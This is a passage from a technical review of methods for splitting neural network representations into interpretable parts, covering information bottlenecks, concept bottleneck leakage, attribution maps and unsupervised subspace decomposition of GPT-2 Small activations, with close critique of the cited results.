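The most direct test is to train a fresh network to predict the task code from the remainder. On MNIST, He and Toyoizumi estimated that the two shared less than 0.1 nats of information whenever γ was above 0.0005. That is under 5% of the 2.3 nats needed to identify a digit. However, their main MNIST experiments used a γ of 0.0004, just outside that range, and a stronger predictor might find more shared information.

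Another test is to vary one unit of the remainder, hold everything else fixed, and look at the decoder's picture. He and Toyoizumi did this with the five units that carried the most information about the image, and the digit never changed. But the remainder may still contain information about the digit, because a decoder that already gets the digit from Y₁ may ignore a second copy in the remainder, and changing one unit at a time can miss information that several units hold jointly.

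When an object's colour code was replaced with another object's and its remainder was kept, the decoder drew the same object in the new colour. Swapping the material code turned rubber into metal, and blending two colour codes produced a colour that isn't in the dataset. These swaps show that the decoder takes colour from the colour code, but the evidence is a few example pictures, with no success rate.

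Another check is to compare the remainder before and after removing the information that a new task uses. On MNIST, one later task was to predict the amount of ink in the image. Before He and Toyoizumi removed the ink code, its correlations with five units of the remainder ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. Afterwards, four were at or below 0.03 and the fifth was 0.19. Correlation measures only linear dependence, so some of the ink information may remain in another form.

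### Invertible networks

A bottleneck can discard information that a later task needs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoid this with an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards to recover the input exactly. On MNIST, ten of the outputs are the scores for the ten digits. The remaining outputs, called the nuisance part, play no role in the classification.

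If Y_s is the scores and Y_n is the nuisance part, the chain rule gives

I(X;Z) = I(Y_s;Z) + I(Y_n;Z|Y_s).

Ordinary training raises I(Y_s;Z), but it doesn't stop the nuisance part, Y_n, from holding the label as well. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the nuisance part alone, it had an error rate of 0.34% on the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

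They also combined the class scores from one image with the nuisance part of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The same happened with ImageNet photographs and all 1,000 class scores. An approximate version of the swap worked on a standard network that isn't invertible. Setting some units aside for the label therefore doesn't stop the other units from carrying information about it.

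Their remedy adds a second classifier during training, which learns to predict the label from the nuisance part while the main network learns to make it fail. Another term in the loss pushes the two parts towards independence. After training, swapping the nuisance part changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The main network's error was 0.38%, and a classifier trained separately on the nuisance part now had an error of 27.70%.

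Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that most of the label information has left the nuisance part, but this overstates how much has left. Guessing among ten digits would give 90% errors, while a classifier using the nuisance part is wrong only 27.7% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the nuisance part must still contain at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify the digit. He and Toyoizumi's predictor recovered less than 0.15 bits from their remainder.

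Style may explain how the nuisance part can pass the swap test and still hold so much information about the digit. In He and Toyoizumi's ink task, zeros used the most ink on average and ones the least, so the amount of ink alone narrows down the digit. A nuisance part can contain such hints without determining which digit appears. Their remainder network receives the predicted digit, so it could store how much ink an image has compared with the average for that digit, which would reveal less about which digit it is.

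Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the nuisance part holds no label information, the scores will keep all of the label information even when the data change. The proof assumes that the change doesn't make the nuisance part more informative and that the two parts don't combine as in the XOR code. To test the idea, they added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the label, and left it out of the test images. The invertible network misclassified 57% of the test images with ordinary training and 35% with the new loss. When a background texture revealed the label instead, the new loss reduced errors from 74% to 60%. They highlight larger improvements of about 38 and 28 points, but those use a different kind of network as the baseline.

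An invertible network would preserve the difference between a cube and a cylinder, but its nuisance part would be almost as large as the image, and nobody has simplified what that part contains.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak", from an image, and then predict the label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. A person can read the concepts, correct a wrong one, and see how the prediction changes. But the basic design has no separate place for information the concepts leave out. If the label depends on such information, training tends to push it into the concept scores. This is called leakage, and He and Toyoizumi give it as a reason for using a bottleneck.

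Suppose the label is 1 when at least one of two concepts is present. Each concept is present with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The true value of concept 1 then carries 0.31 bits about the label, whose entropy is 0.81 bits. Suppose also that the model's score for concept 1 is 0.9 when the concept is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model is always right about concept 1. Yet its score also determines the label, because the label is 0 exactly when the score is 0.1.

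Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this excess. If cᵢ is the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, their concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;Z) − I(cᵢ;Z)] / H(Z)).

In the example, this is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two scores share to how much the true concepts share.

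Concept accuracy can miss leakage. In one comparison by Parisini and colleagues, two models both predicted every concept perfectly. When the true concepts replaced the models' scores, one model matched a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower because its final stage had relied on other information in the scores. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

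They traced leakage to four causes: too little weight on learning the concepts, concept scores that can hold more information than a yes or no, missing concepts, and a final stage too simple for the task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Estimates of leakage also depend on the tools used to make them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested another information measure on synthetic data and found that its stability varied with the classifier used to compute it.

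"Hard" models pass on only a yes or no for each concept and learn the concepts separately from the label. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by definition, and both of their leakage scores for these models were near zero. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model without leakage may still not detect its concepts in the image. CUB, the standard test for these models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a model can recognise the species by any means and then predict the labels that go with it. It may predict a curved beak for a photograph that doesn't show the beak. Its leakage score would still be zero, because its predictions match the labels exactly.

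Those shared labels match the annotator's record for an individual photograph only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues reached at most 37.5% accuracy when they predicted species from the annotators' own records, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. Only one person annotated each photograph, so 37.5% is a rough reference rather than an upper limit.

To find where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers restricted a model to small patches of the image. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra class information had come from features spread across the image. Even the restricted models often used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail.

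A low score can also mean that someone measured the wrong part of the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a version that represents each concept with a vector, and 0.002 for an energy-based version, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's score is so low only because the model predicts the label from the image, bypassing its concepts.

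### Removing the leak or giving it a place

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training requires each unit to hold its concept but doesn't prevent it from holding more. They add a penalty on I(Yⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that unit Yⱼ has about the image beyond its concept Cⱼ. In practice, a small function predicts the unit's activation from the true concept, and the loss penalises the difference. He and Toyoizumi penalise all the information in their remainder, but this penalty applies only to information that the unit's concept doesn't explain.

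To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues treated some properties as nuisances and estimated how much of the nuisances' entropy the units removed beyond what the concepts explained. The table gives their averages for Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated rooms that each contain one object, and for CUB.

| Model | Shapes3D: nuisance information | Shapes3D: label accuracy | CUB: nuisance information | CUB: label accuracy |
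|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Added penalty, weak | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Added penalty, medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Added penalty, strong | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The Shapes3D label is the object's shape, and the concepts reveal very little about it, so a bottleneck that carries only the concepts should give an accuracy of about 30%. With the weak penalty, the measured nuisance information is only 2.5%, yet accuracy is still 100%, so the units must contain the shape itself. The nuisance measure missed this leakage because it covered only the colours of the floor and walls. On CUB, even the strong penalty removed only about a third of the measured leakage.

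*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports higher label accuracy and much less leakage across six families of models. Its objective compresses the information the concepts hold about the image but preserves what they hold about the label, which gives less reason to expect a loss of label information. The paper measures leakage with two older scores that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. One was high even for hard models, and the other tended to move in the wrong direction.

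Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a strict model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra, unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well.

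In his account, leakage is benign when it meets two conditions. The extra units, R, should supply what the concepts C lack about the label, so that I(Z;R|C) ≈ I(Z;X|C). The information each concept gives about the label should also be in the unit a person would edit. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes the model's errors when every concept has its true value. R is then a remainder for a single label, while the remainder in He and Toyoizumi's work must meet a harder requirement, because it has to help rebuild the whole image for tasks nobody has chosen yet.

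Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that these conditions don't make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already noted that safety also depends on how the final stage uses the units. They construct a case where the condition on where concept information sits holds exactly and the other holds as closely as one likes, but correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount. This could happen, for example, if the extra units have learned to compensate for a concept the model often gets wrong. When someone corrects the concept, the compensation stays and causes a new error.

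People are also unlikely to check hundreds of concepts for each image. Verghese and colleagues found that training with every concept corrected doesn't reliably prevent harm when a person corrects only a few. Such harm became much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy, when training also penalized each further correction that increased the error.

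## Measuring how a new task draws on each part

Once the parts are separate, He and Toyoizumi train the network on a new task and measure how much the solution draws on each part, including the remainder.

### A bottleneck for every part

He and Toyoizumi freeze the parts and pass each one, Yᵢ, through its own small noisy network. The output, Y₍ᵢ∩new₎, is a reduced version of the part. A final network sees only these reduced versions and has to predict the new label, Z_new. Training maximises

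I(all the Y₍ᵢ∩new₎; Z_new) − γ Σ I(Y₍ᵢ∩new₎;Yᵢ).

The penalty is the same for every nat that passes through a bottleneck, whichever part it comes from, so the network performs best when only the information the task needs passes through. The amounts that pass through, I(Y₍ᵢ∩new₎;Yᵢ), form a vector with one entry per part.

The vector depends on the penalty γ. For one CLEVR task, He and Toyoizumi tried twelve values from 0 to 2. At γ = 0, information came through from every part, including parts irrelevant to the task. Accuracy hardly changed as γ rose to 0.5, then fell quickly. They considered values from 0.01 to 0.2 usable and chose 0.04.

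In *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, Murphy and Bassett (2023) put a bottleneck on each of the ten binary inputs to a logic circuit. They varied the penalty for passing information through the bottlenecks across a whole range and recorded how much information came from each input at each step. When very little could get through, it came from the input that passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output. As more got through, a second input also contributed. A single sweep of the penalty found most of the best sets of inputs among the 1,024 possible sets. The method also handled 100 density measurements of a simulated glass, where about 20 bits predicted a sudden rearrangement with 91.3% accuracy.

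### Two tasks on handwritten digits

On MNIST, the parts are the digit and the remainder. When the new task was to tell whether the digit is odd or even, 0.702 nats of information came from the digit code and 0.002 from the remainder. The expected amount is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, all from the digit.

Predicting the amount of ink took 1.498 nats from the digit code and 2.045 from the remainder. The reduced digit code ordered the ten digits by their average ink, and the remainder supplied information about the individual image. There is no expected value to compare these two amounts with, because the amount of ink is continuous and a more precise prediction needs more information. He and Toyoizumi also penalized information less for this task than for odd and even.

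He and Toyoizumi built 16 tasks with known requirements. One task is to identify which of five groups a digit belongs to and whether the image has more or less ink than is usual for that digit. This should require ln 5 = 1.609 nats from the digit code and ln 2 = 0.693 nats from the remainder. Across the 16 tasks, the measured values for the digit code were very close to those expected. The values for the remainder rose with the requirement but were too high, which they attribute to an imperfect bottleneck. They also added up the information in four units, which counts any information those units share more than once.

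### "Green metal", worked by hand

In the CLEVR tasks, the network sees four pictures, and only one contains the target, such as a green metal object. The network never receives the question in words and has to infer the target from examples. Each scene in *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) has three to ten objects with random properties. The bottlenecks act on each object separately, so the entries are in nats per object.

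One of the eight colours is green, so whether an object is green has an entropy of −(1/8) ln(1/8) − (7/8) ln(7/8) = 0.260 + 0.117 = 0.377 nats. Half the objects are metal, so whether an object is metal has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The task requires both amounts in full. The colour bottleneck receives no information about material, so it can't transmit less colour information for rubber objects. He and Toyoizumi measured 0.345 nats from colour and 0.686 nats from material.

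The table gives their measurements, with the expected values in brackets. A plain 0 means that they expected nothing and measured less than 0.001.

| Target | Position | Colour | Material | Remainder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green metal | 0 | 0.345 (0.377) | 0.686 (0.693) | 0 | 99.3% |
| Left rubber | 0.56 (0.52) | 0 | 0.688 (0.693) | 0.01 (0) | 97.0% |
| Small yellow | 0 | 0.343 (0.377) | 0 | 0.70 (0.693) | 99.2% |
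| Red cube | 0 | 0.381 (0.377) | 0 | 0.89 (0.637) | 95.8% |
| Right cylinder | 0.59 (0.51) | 0 | 0 | 0.88 (0.637) | 94.8% |
| Large sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 (0.451) | 99.4% |

Every row shows the task drawing on the right parts. The amounts match expectations less closely, and the one for "large sphere" looks impossible. One object in six is a large sphere, so the expected amount is 0.451 nats, yet the network chose the right picture 99.4% of the time using 0.31 nats.

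The expected value is probably wrong because it treats the objects as if they came from random scenes. About two thirds of random scenes contain a large sphere, but only one in four pictures in this task does. If every number of objects from three to ten is equally common, and the pictures are random scenes chosen so that exactly one of the four contains the target, then only 6.9% of the objects are large spheres and the entropy is 0.250 nats. The measured 0.31 is above this corrected requirement. The same correction gives 0.348 nats for green, 0.348 for yellow and 0.380 for red, all within 0.005 of the measurements.

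It doesn't help with the red cube or the right-hand cylinder, where the remainder supplied about 0.25 nats too much. He and Toyoizumi found that the reduced remainder held 0.662 nats about whether an object is small, 0.432 about whether it is a cube and 0.408 about whether it is a cylinder. They describe the thresholds they compare these values with as percentiles of chance, but the thresholds are exactly what a yes-or-no code would carry if it were right 99%, 95% or 90% of the time. Read that way, the code for size is right more than 99% of the time, and the codes for cube and cylinder about 94% and 93%.

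Roughly half of the 0.89 nats for the red cube was information other than whether the object is a cube. A large entry can mean that the part stores a property badly and the network has to take a lot of other information along with it. In one failure that He and Toyoizumi examined, the code for red was reliable, but the other code missed a cube and mistook a cylinder for a cube.

### When a part says nothing about the answer

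He and Toyoizumi also changed "and" to "exclusive or", so that the target was an object that is green or metal but not both. Half the green objects meet this condition, and so do half the others, so the colour code alone carries no information about whether an object qualifies. The bottleneck still let through 0.388 nats of colour, along with 0.575 of material, and accuracy was 99.4%. The vector can therefore register a part that is useful only in combination with another, which is called synergy.

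The answer depends on material, although the paper states that it is independent of material too. Seven eighths of metal objects qualify, but only one eighth of rubber ones do. Colour is the real test of the paper's claim, and the claim holds for it. The entry for material is low because three of the four pictures must contain no qualifying object, which makes metal rarer. The corrected requirement is 0.574 nats, almost exactly the measured amount.

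The two versions of the task have similar vectors, with entries of 0.345 and 0.686 for "and" and 0.388 and 0.575 for "exclusive or". The entries show which parts a solution needs, but little about how the network combines them.

### What happens without splitting

To find out whether the split was necessary, He and Toyoizumi replaced the remainder with an ordinary code trained to rebuild the whole image, with no penalty on information. The codes for position, colour and material were still available, but in all six tasks the network took less than 0.001 nats from each and took its information from the unsplit code instead. In the "green metal" task, it took 0.201 nats from that code. Accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.9%, higher than with the split in every task.

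He and Toyoizumi explain this by ambiguity, since the network could now find the same information in two places. But the objective also favors the unsplit code. With the split code, it penalized the network for using 0.345 + 0.686 = 1.031 nats. With the unsplit code, the network can compute whether an object is both green and metal before the bottleneck and send only the result. One object in 16 is green metal, so the result has an entropy of 0.234 nats, or 0.190 after the correction for the choice of pictures. The measured 0.201 fits this explanation well. *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022) makes the general point that a bottleneck placed after the whole input has been processed does not penalize complicated relationships between the input's components.

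Splitting therefore changes the computation that the vector describes. It makes the network send colour and material separately and combine them afterwards, which takes five times as much information as an unsplit network uses. The unsplit network's single entry of 0.201 doesn't show which properties it used. The vector for "green metal" accurately describes the split network, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary network handles colour and material separately. Even the split network can save information by combining properties early, as it does in the "large sphere" task. Size and shape are both in the remainder, so the network could combine them before sending and use 0.31 nats, when sending them separately would have taken about 1.3.

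Concept models that add an unlabelled channel have a similar weakness. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) warns that the final predictor may bypass the concepts entirely, and evaluates these models using predictions that depend only on the concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) learn how the extra channel varies with the concepts rather than trying to make it independent of them. When a person corrects a concept, their model therefore also adjusts the related information in the channel.

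### Making a new part, and why order matters

If a new task uses the remainder, its reduced form, Y₍else∩new₎, becomes a separate part. He and Toyoizumi tested this after the "small yellow" task. They never gave the network a label for size, but changing the new part's code made the decoder draw the same object large instead of small.

The network could isolate size because it already had a code for colour. If "large sphere" had come first, the new part would probably have encoded whether an object is a large sphere, without separating size from shape. The parts therefore depend on the network's earlier tasks as well as the structure of the images.

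He and Toyoizumi suggest another case, in which a network learns to find red cubes, red spheres and red cylinders before it learns "red". It should then solve "red" by checking for all three. If each part is a plain yes-or-no code, each of the three entries in the network's vector is 0.173 nats, for a total of 0.52. A network that learned colours first would have a single entry of 0.377. Both vectors would correctly describe a network that recognises red. He and Toyoizumi leave the best order as an open question and note that few datasets contain a suitable series of related tasks. They also assume that parts never change once formed, so a network that starts with an awkward set has to keep it.

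### The same device applied to image positions

A bottleneck can also go on each position in an image, and the vector then becomes a heat map. In the method of Schulz and colleagues, which adds noise to one layer of a finished network, each activation y becomes

λy + (1−λ)ε,

where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as that activation has across many images. The activation passes unchanged if λ is 1, and only noise passes if λ is 0. For each image, they fit λ in ten steps, with ten noisy copies of the image at each, and put a price on the information that gets through.

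If we rescale an activation to a value y with mean 0 and variance 1, its estimated information is ½(λ²y² + (1−λ)² − 1 − 2 ln(1−λ)) nats. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, this is 0 bits at λ = 0, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. A position's score in the heat map is the sum of these estimates over its activations. The calculation treats activations as independent and Gaussian, so it can overestimate the information but not underestimate it.

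The maps locate objects well. Schulz and colleagues took images with a box drawn around the object. For a box containing n pixels, they selected the n highest-scoring pixels in the image and measured the share that fell inside the box. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best other method and 17% for random scores.

But the noise also changes the network's predictions. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the images correctly without the noise and 98.4% with the fitted noise. Schulz and colleagues fit the noise to the correct class, so it can remove evidence for the wrong ones. For more than a fifth of the images, the map explains a correct answer that the original network didn't give. The number of bits also depends on the weight of the penalty on information. When they raised this weight a hundredfold, the average information per activation fell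 from 0.248 to 0.019 bits and accuracy dropped to 42.7%. Comparing bits across images and models therefore requires the same penalty weight and a comparable layer, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale.

The maps also depend on the choice of layer, which has caused further problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the overestimate grows in early layers. In a photograph of a broom, the map from a deep layer highlighted the broom, while the map from the first layer spread the information so evenly that the broom barely stood out. They use a deep layer to find the relevant features and then fit a second bottleneck to the pixels. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret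 Vision Transformers* that one layer's map might highlight a person and another's the person's racket. No single layer was best for most images, so they fit one value of λ per patch and use it in all the chosen layers.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to language models. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extends it to models that match images with captions. This version needs no class label, because it keeps whatever in the image helps to predict the caption's features, and whatever in the caption helps to predict the image's. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) objects that the random noise and the chosen penalty on information can both change the explanation.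 Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that the method still highlights something when the caption has nothing to do with the image. Their version estimates how reliable each pair is and gives unreliable pairs less weight. The original method also needs a separate search for every map, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods.

Training a network with its bottlenecks in place avoids measuring it under noise it never learned to handle. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* trains a small image classifier with a bottleneck on each of its 36 attention heads, then adds up the information at each patch, in nats, to make a map. Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs was 69.2% when patches could exchange no information and 78.2% in the ordinary network. Exchanging about one nat for every ten patches was enough to add one or two points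 to the 69.2%. Under the strongest penalty on information, only one head still sent any, and it appeared to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. Pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into an image moved that head's message steadily further in the same direction.

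## Splitting activations into independent subspaces without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) splits the activations of an already trained language model using only the activations. He and Toyoizumi instead build their parts from labelled tasks, and their networks have to learn new codes. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), divides a layer into subspaces that share as little information as possible. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations, and each direction can combine the activity of every neuron in the layer.

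Tasks can use separate subspaces of a network's activations even when they share neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on eleven tasks and tried to damage performance on one task while sparing another, and then the reverse. In networks with tanh units, the best division of the neurons scored 0.08 on their index of selective damage, while dividing the activation space after a rotation scored 0.37.

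### Features that never occur together

Language models seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the previous word is *the*", that has its own direction in the space of activations. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, and researchers call the resulting overlap superposition.

For example, five features in two dimensions could point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When only one is active, the activation points to its corner, so a later layer can tell which feature it is. When two non-neighbouring features are equally active, their sum points exactly at the corner between them, which represents a third feature.

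Earlier experiments had linked superposition to sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusivity may be more fundamental. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a", so the directions for those two features can overlap without causing confusion. But a feature for the previous word and a feature for the text's topic can both be active at once, so an overlap between their directions would cause errors. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to have its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

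They tested this with a toy model that squeezes 40 features, x, into 12 dimensions and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The features formed two groups of 20. A quarter of the time, no feature in a given group was active, and the rest of the time exactly one was, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The trained model left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Each group took up five dimensions. Directions within a group overlapped, while directions from different groups were at right angles.

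The arrangement of the groups depends on how often they are active together and how many dimensions are available. When each group was inactive three quarters of the time, the two groups overlapped slightly. When four groups had to fit into ten dimensions, two of them shared directions.

### The algorithm

NDM looks for such subspaces without knowing the features or W.

1. Collect a layer's activations on ordinary text and multiply each one by a matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it.
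2. Cut the resulting coordinates into equal blocks. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 768 coordinates per layer, which makes 24 blocks of 32.
3. In each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour, using only that block's coordinates. Two activations can be neighbours in one block and far apart in another. The largest searches covered about 410,000 activations.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten the average distance to these neighbours.
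5. Every few thousand steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks with KSG, a nearest-neighbour estimator, and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and stop when no pair exceeds it.

One layer of GPT-2 Small took about two hours on a single data-centre chip.

The earlier example of coloured balls and cubes shows why the distance between neighbouring points helps separate colour from shape. Suppose each of the four kinds of object produces a small round cloud of activations. If one coordinate holds colour and the other holds shape, the points form two clusters along each coordinate. If the coordinates instead hold the sum and difference of colour and shape, the same number of points is spread over three clusters along each coordinate, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour along a coordinate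 is about 1.5 times as long. Rotating the coordinates to shorten that distance therefore recovers one coordinate for colour and one for shape.

In the toy model with 40 features, NDM produced two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. In a version with four groups, the pairs of blocks that belonged together scored 0.49 and 0.55 in step 5, and every other pair scored below 0.03, so it was easy to decide which to merge. The splits were close but imperfect for 160 features in 32 dimensions and for 400 in 64. Huang and Hahn found that R sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block, even after they added a step that scrambled the worst blocks and tried again.

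### Why shorter distances should mean less dependence

The total correlation between the blocks is the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, because it neither stretches nor compresses the space. So any rotation that reduces the sum of the blocks' entropies reduces the total correlation by the same amount.

This argument comes from signal processing. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz) uses it to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several groups of people at a party. *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) had already estimated the entropies from distances between neighbours. Huang and Hahn add the link to superposition and a much larger scale. For comparison, the mixture in an experiment in *Estimation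 of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) had 18 dimensions.

The step from entropy to distance is heuristic. The standard estimate of a block's entropy uses the average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour, but NDM minimises the average distance itself. The two can move in opposite directions. If two points have neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 10, the average distance is 5.05 and the average logarithm is 0. If both distances become 2, the average distance falls to 2, but the average logarithm rises to 0.69. The standard estimate also multiplies the logarithm by the block's dimension. The loss leaves out this factor, which matters once merging has made the blocks unequal. Huang and Hahn tried including the logarithm and found it didn't help.

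The better evidence is that the estimated mutual information between blocks fell considerably during training. But a low estimate doesn't prove that two blocks are independent, because every block in GPT-2 Small has at least 32 dimensions, twice as many as in the tests where Foresti and colleagues found the KSG estimator accurate.

### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested whether the blocks match anything in the model's computation, since low dependence would be of little use if they didn't. They used two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out what information GPT-2 Small uses and where. In one, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it first appeared, and later heads use this information to keep the model from repeating that name.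 In the other task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the correct continuation is a number above 32.

Each test changes one piece of information, such as the order of the two names, and measures which block carries the change. Huang and Hahn run the model on the original sentence and on the altered one. They then run the original again, replacing one block at one layer with its values from the altered sentence, rotating the activation back and running the remaining layers. They repeat this for every block and average the change in the output over 1,000 sentences. They chose layers where the information was already present but no head had yet used it. Replacing a block too early may have no effect, because a later head can write the original information back in.

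If a block corresponds to a variable in the model's computation, almost all of the effect should come from that block. Huang and Hahn measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the effect of patching block i and S is the number of blocks. The result is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and 1 − 1/S if only one has any, which is 0.91 for 11 blocks. They consider scores above 0.6 good.

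A split could get a high score by putting everything in one huge block, so the score is also calculated with each effect divided by the block's dimension, and separately with each effect divided by the block's variance. The last row of the table averages all three versions, and the other rows give the undivided score. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Information changed | Layer | Random rotation | Feature clusters | NDM |
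|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 4 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Last two digits of the first year | 9 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average, all versions of the score | | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The feature clusters come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Huang and Hahn grouped similar directions and turned the groups into subspaces, though these dictionaries weren't designed for that. Blocks made from principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, averaged 0.38 at best.

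NDM succeeded most clearly at isolating information about the previous word. Patching one block shifted the gap between the two names' scores by 3.60, while no other block shifted it by more than 0.03. In the test with years, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the block with the next largest effect lowered it by 5 points.

In both tests at layer 8, the feature clusters concentrated the effect more than NDM did, which may be partly because their blocks were large. Dividing by dimension lowered the clusters' scores from 0.73 and 0.74 to 0.39 and 0.31, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 for NDM after the same division. But when the scores were divided by variance, the clusters still scored higher than NDM on the position of the name at that layer, 0.54 to 0.38.

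Huang and Hahn chose the settings using these same five tests, and 0.71 is the best average from 24 combinations, the worst of which averaged 0.52. But 22 of the 24 beat the feature clusters' best result, so tuning doesn't explain the lead. The split depends on the input text as well as on the model. When they collected activations from text closer to GPT-2's training data, the average fell from 0.71 to about 0.6, possibly because that text was less varied.

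### What the blocks contain

NDM does not label the blocks it returns. To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within that block. The block probably encoded whatever the matching texts had in common.

At layer 4, five of the 11 blocks held slightly different information about the last few words. One held the previous word and was the block that had the large effect in the test. Another held the position in the text, accurate to within a few words, and another held the topic. Another block indicated whether an uncommon word had occurred before, but for other words it held the current word. Huang and Hahn suspect that this block mixes two variables that better training would separate.

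The remaining two blocks at layer 4 and four of the 13 at layer 9 could not be interpreted. These blocks may still be important. In one of them, at layer 4, nearly all the activations point in the same direction and differ mainly in length. A block at layer 8 shows the same pattern, and it had by far the largest effect in the test on the name's position. Its role in that task is fairly clear, but it's still unclear what the block does in ordinary text.

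### Remembered facts and facts from the text

No such detailed accounts exist for the larger models Huang and Hahn tried, Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba and Gemma-2-2B from Google, so the researchers used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. For example, a prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks which prize he won. The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt.

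They altered the prompts in two ways. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model no fact to recall but still lets it copy. Replacing only the first mention breaks the link to the false statement, but the model can still recall the fact. If different blocks handle recall and copying, patching a given block should change the answers when the patch comes from one altered prompt but not the other.

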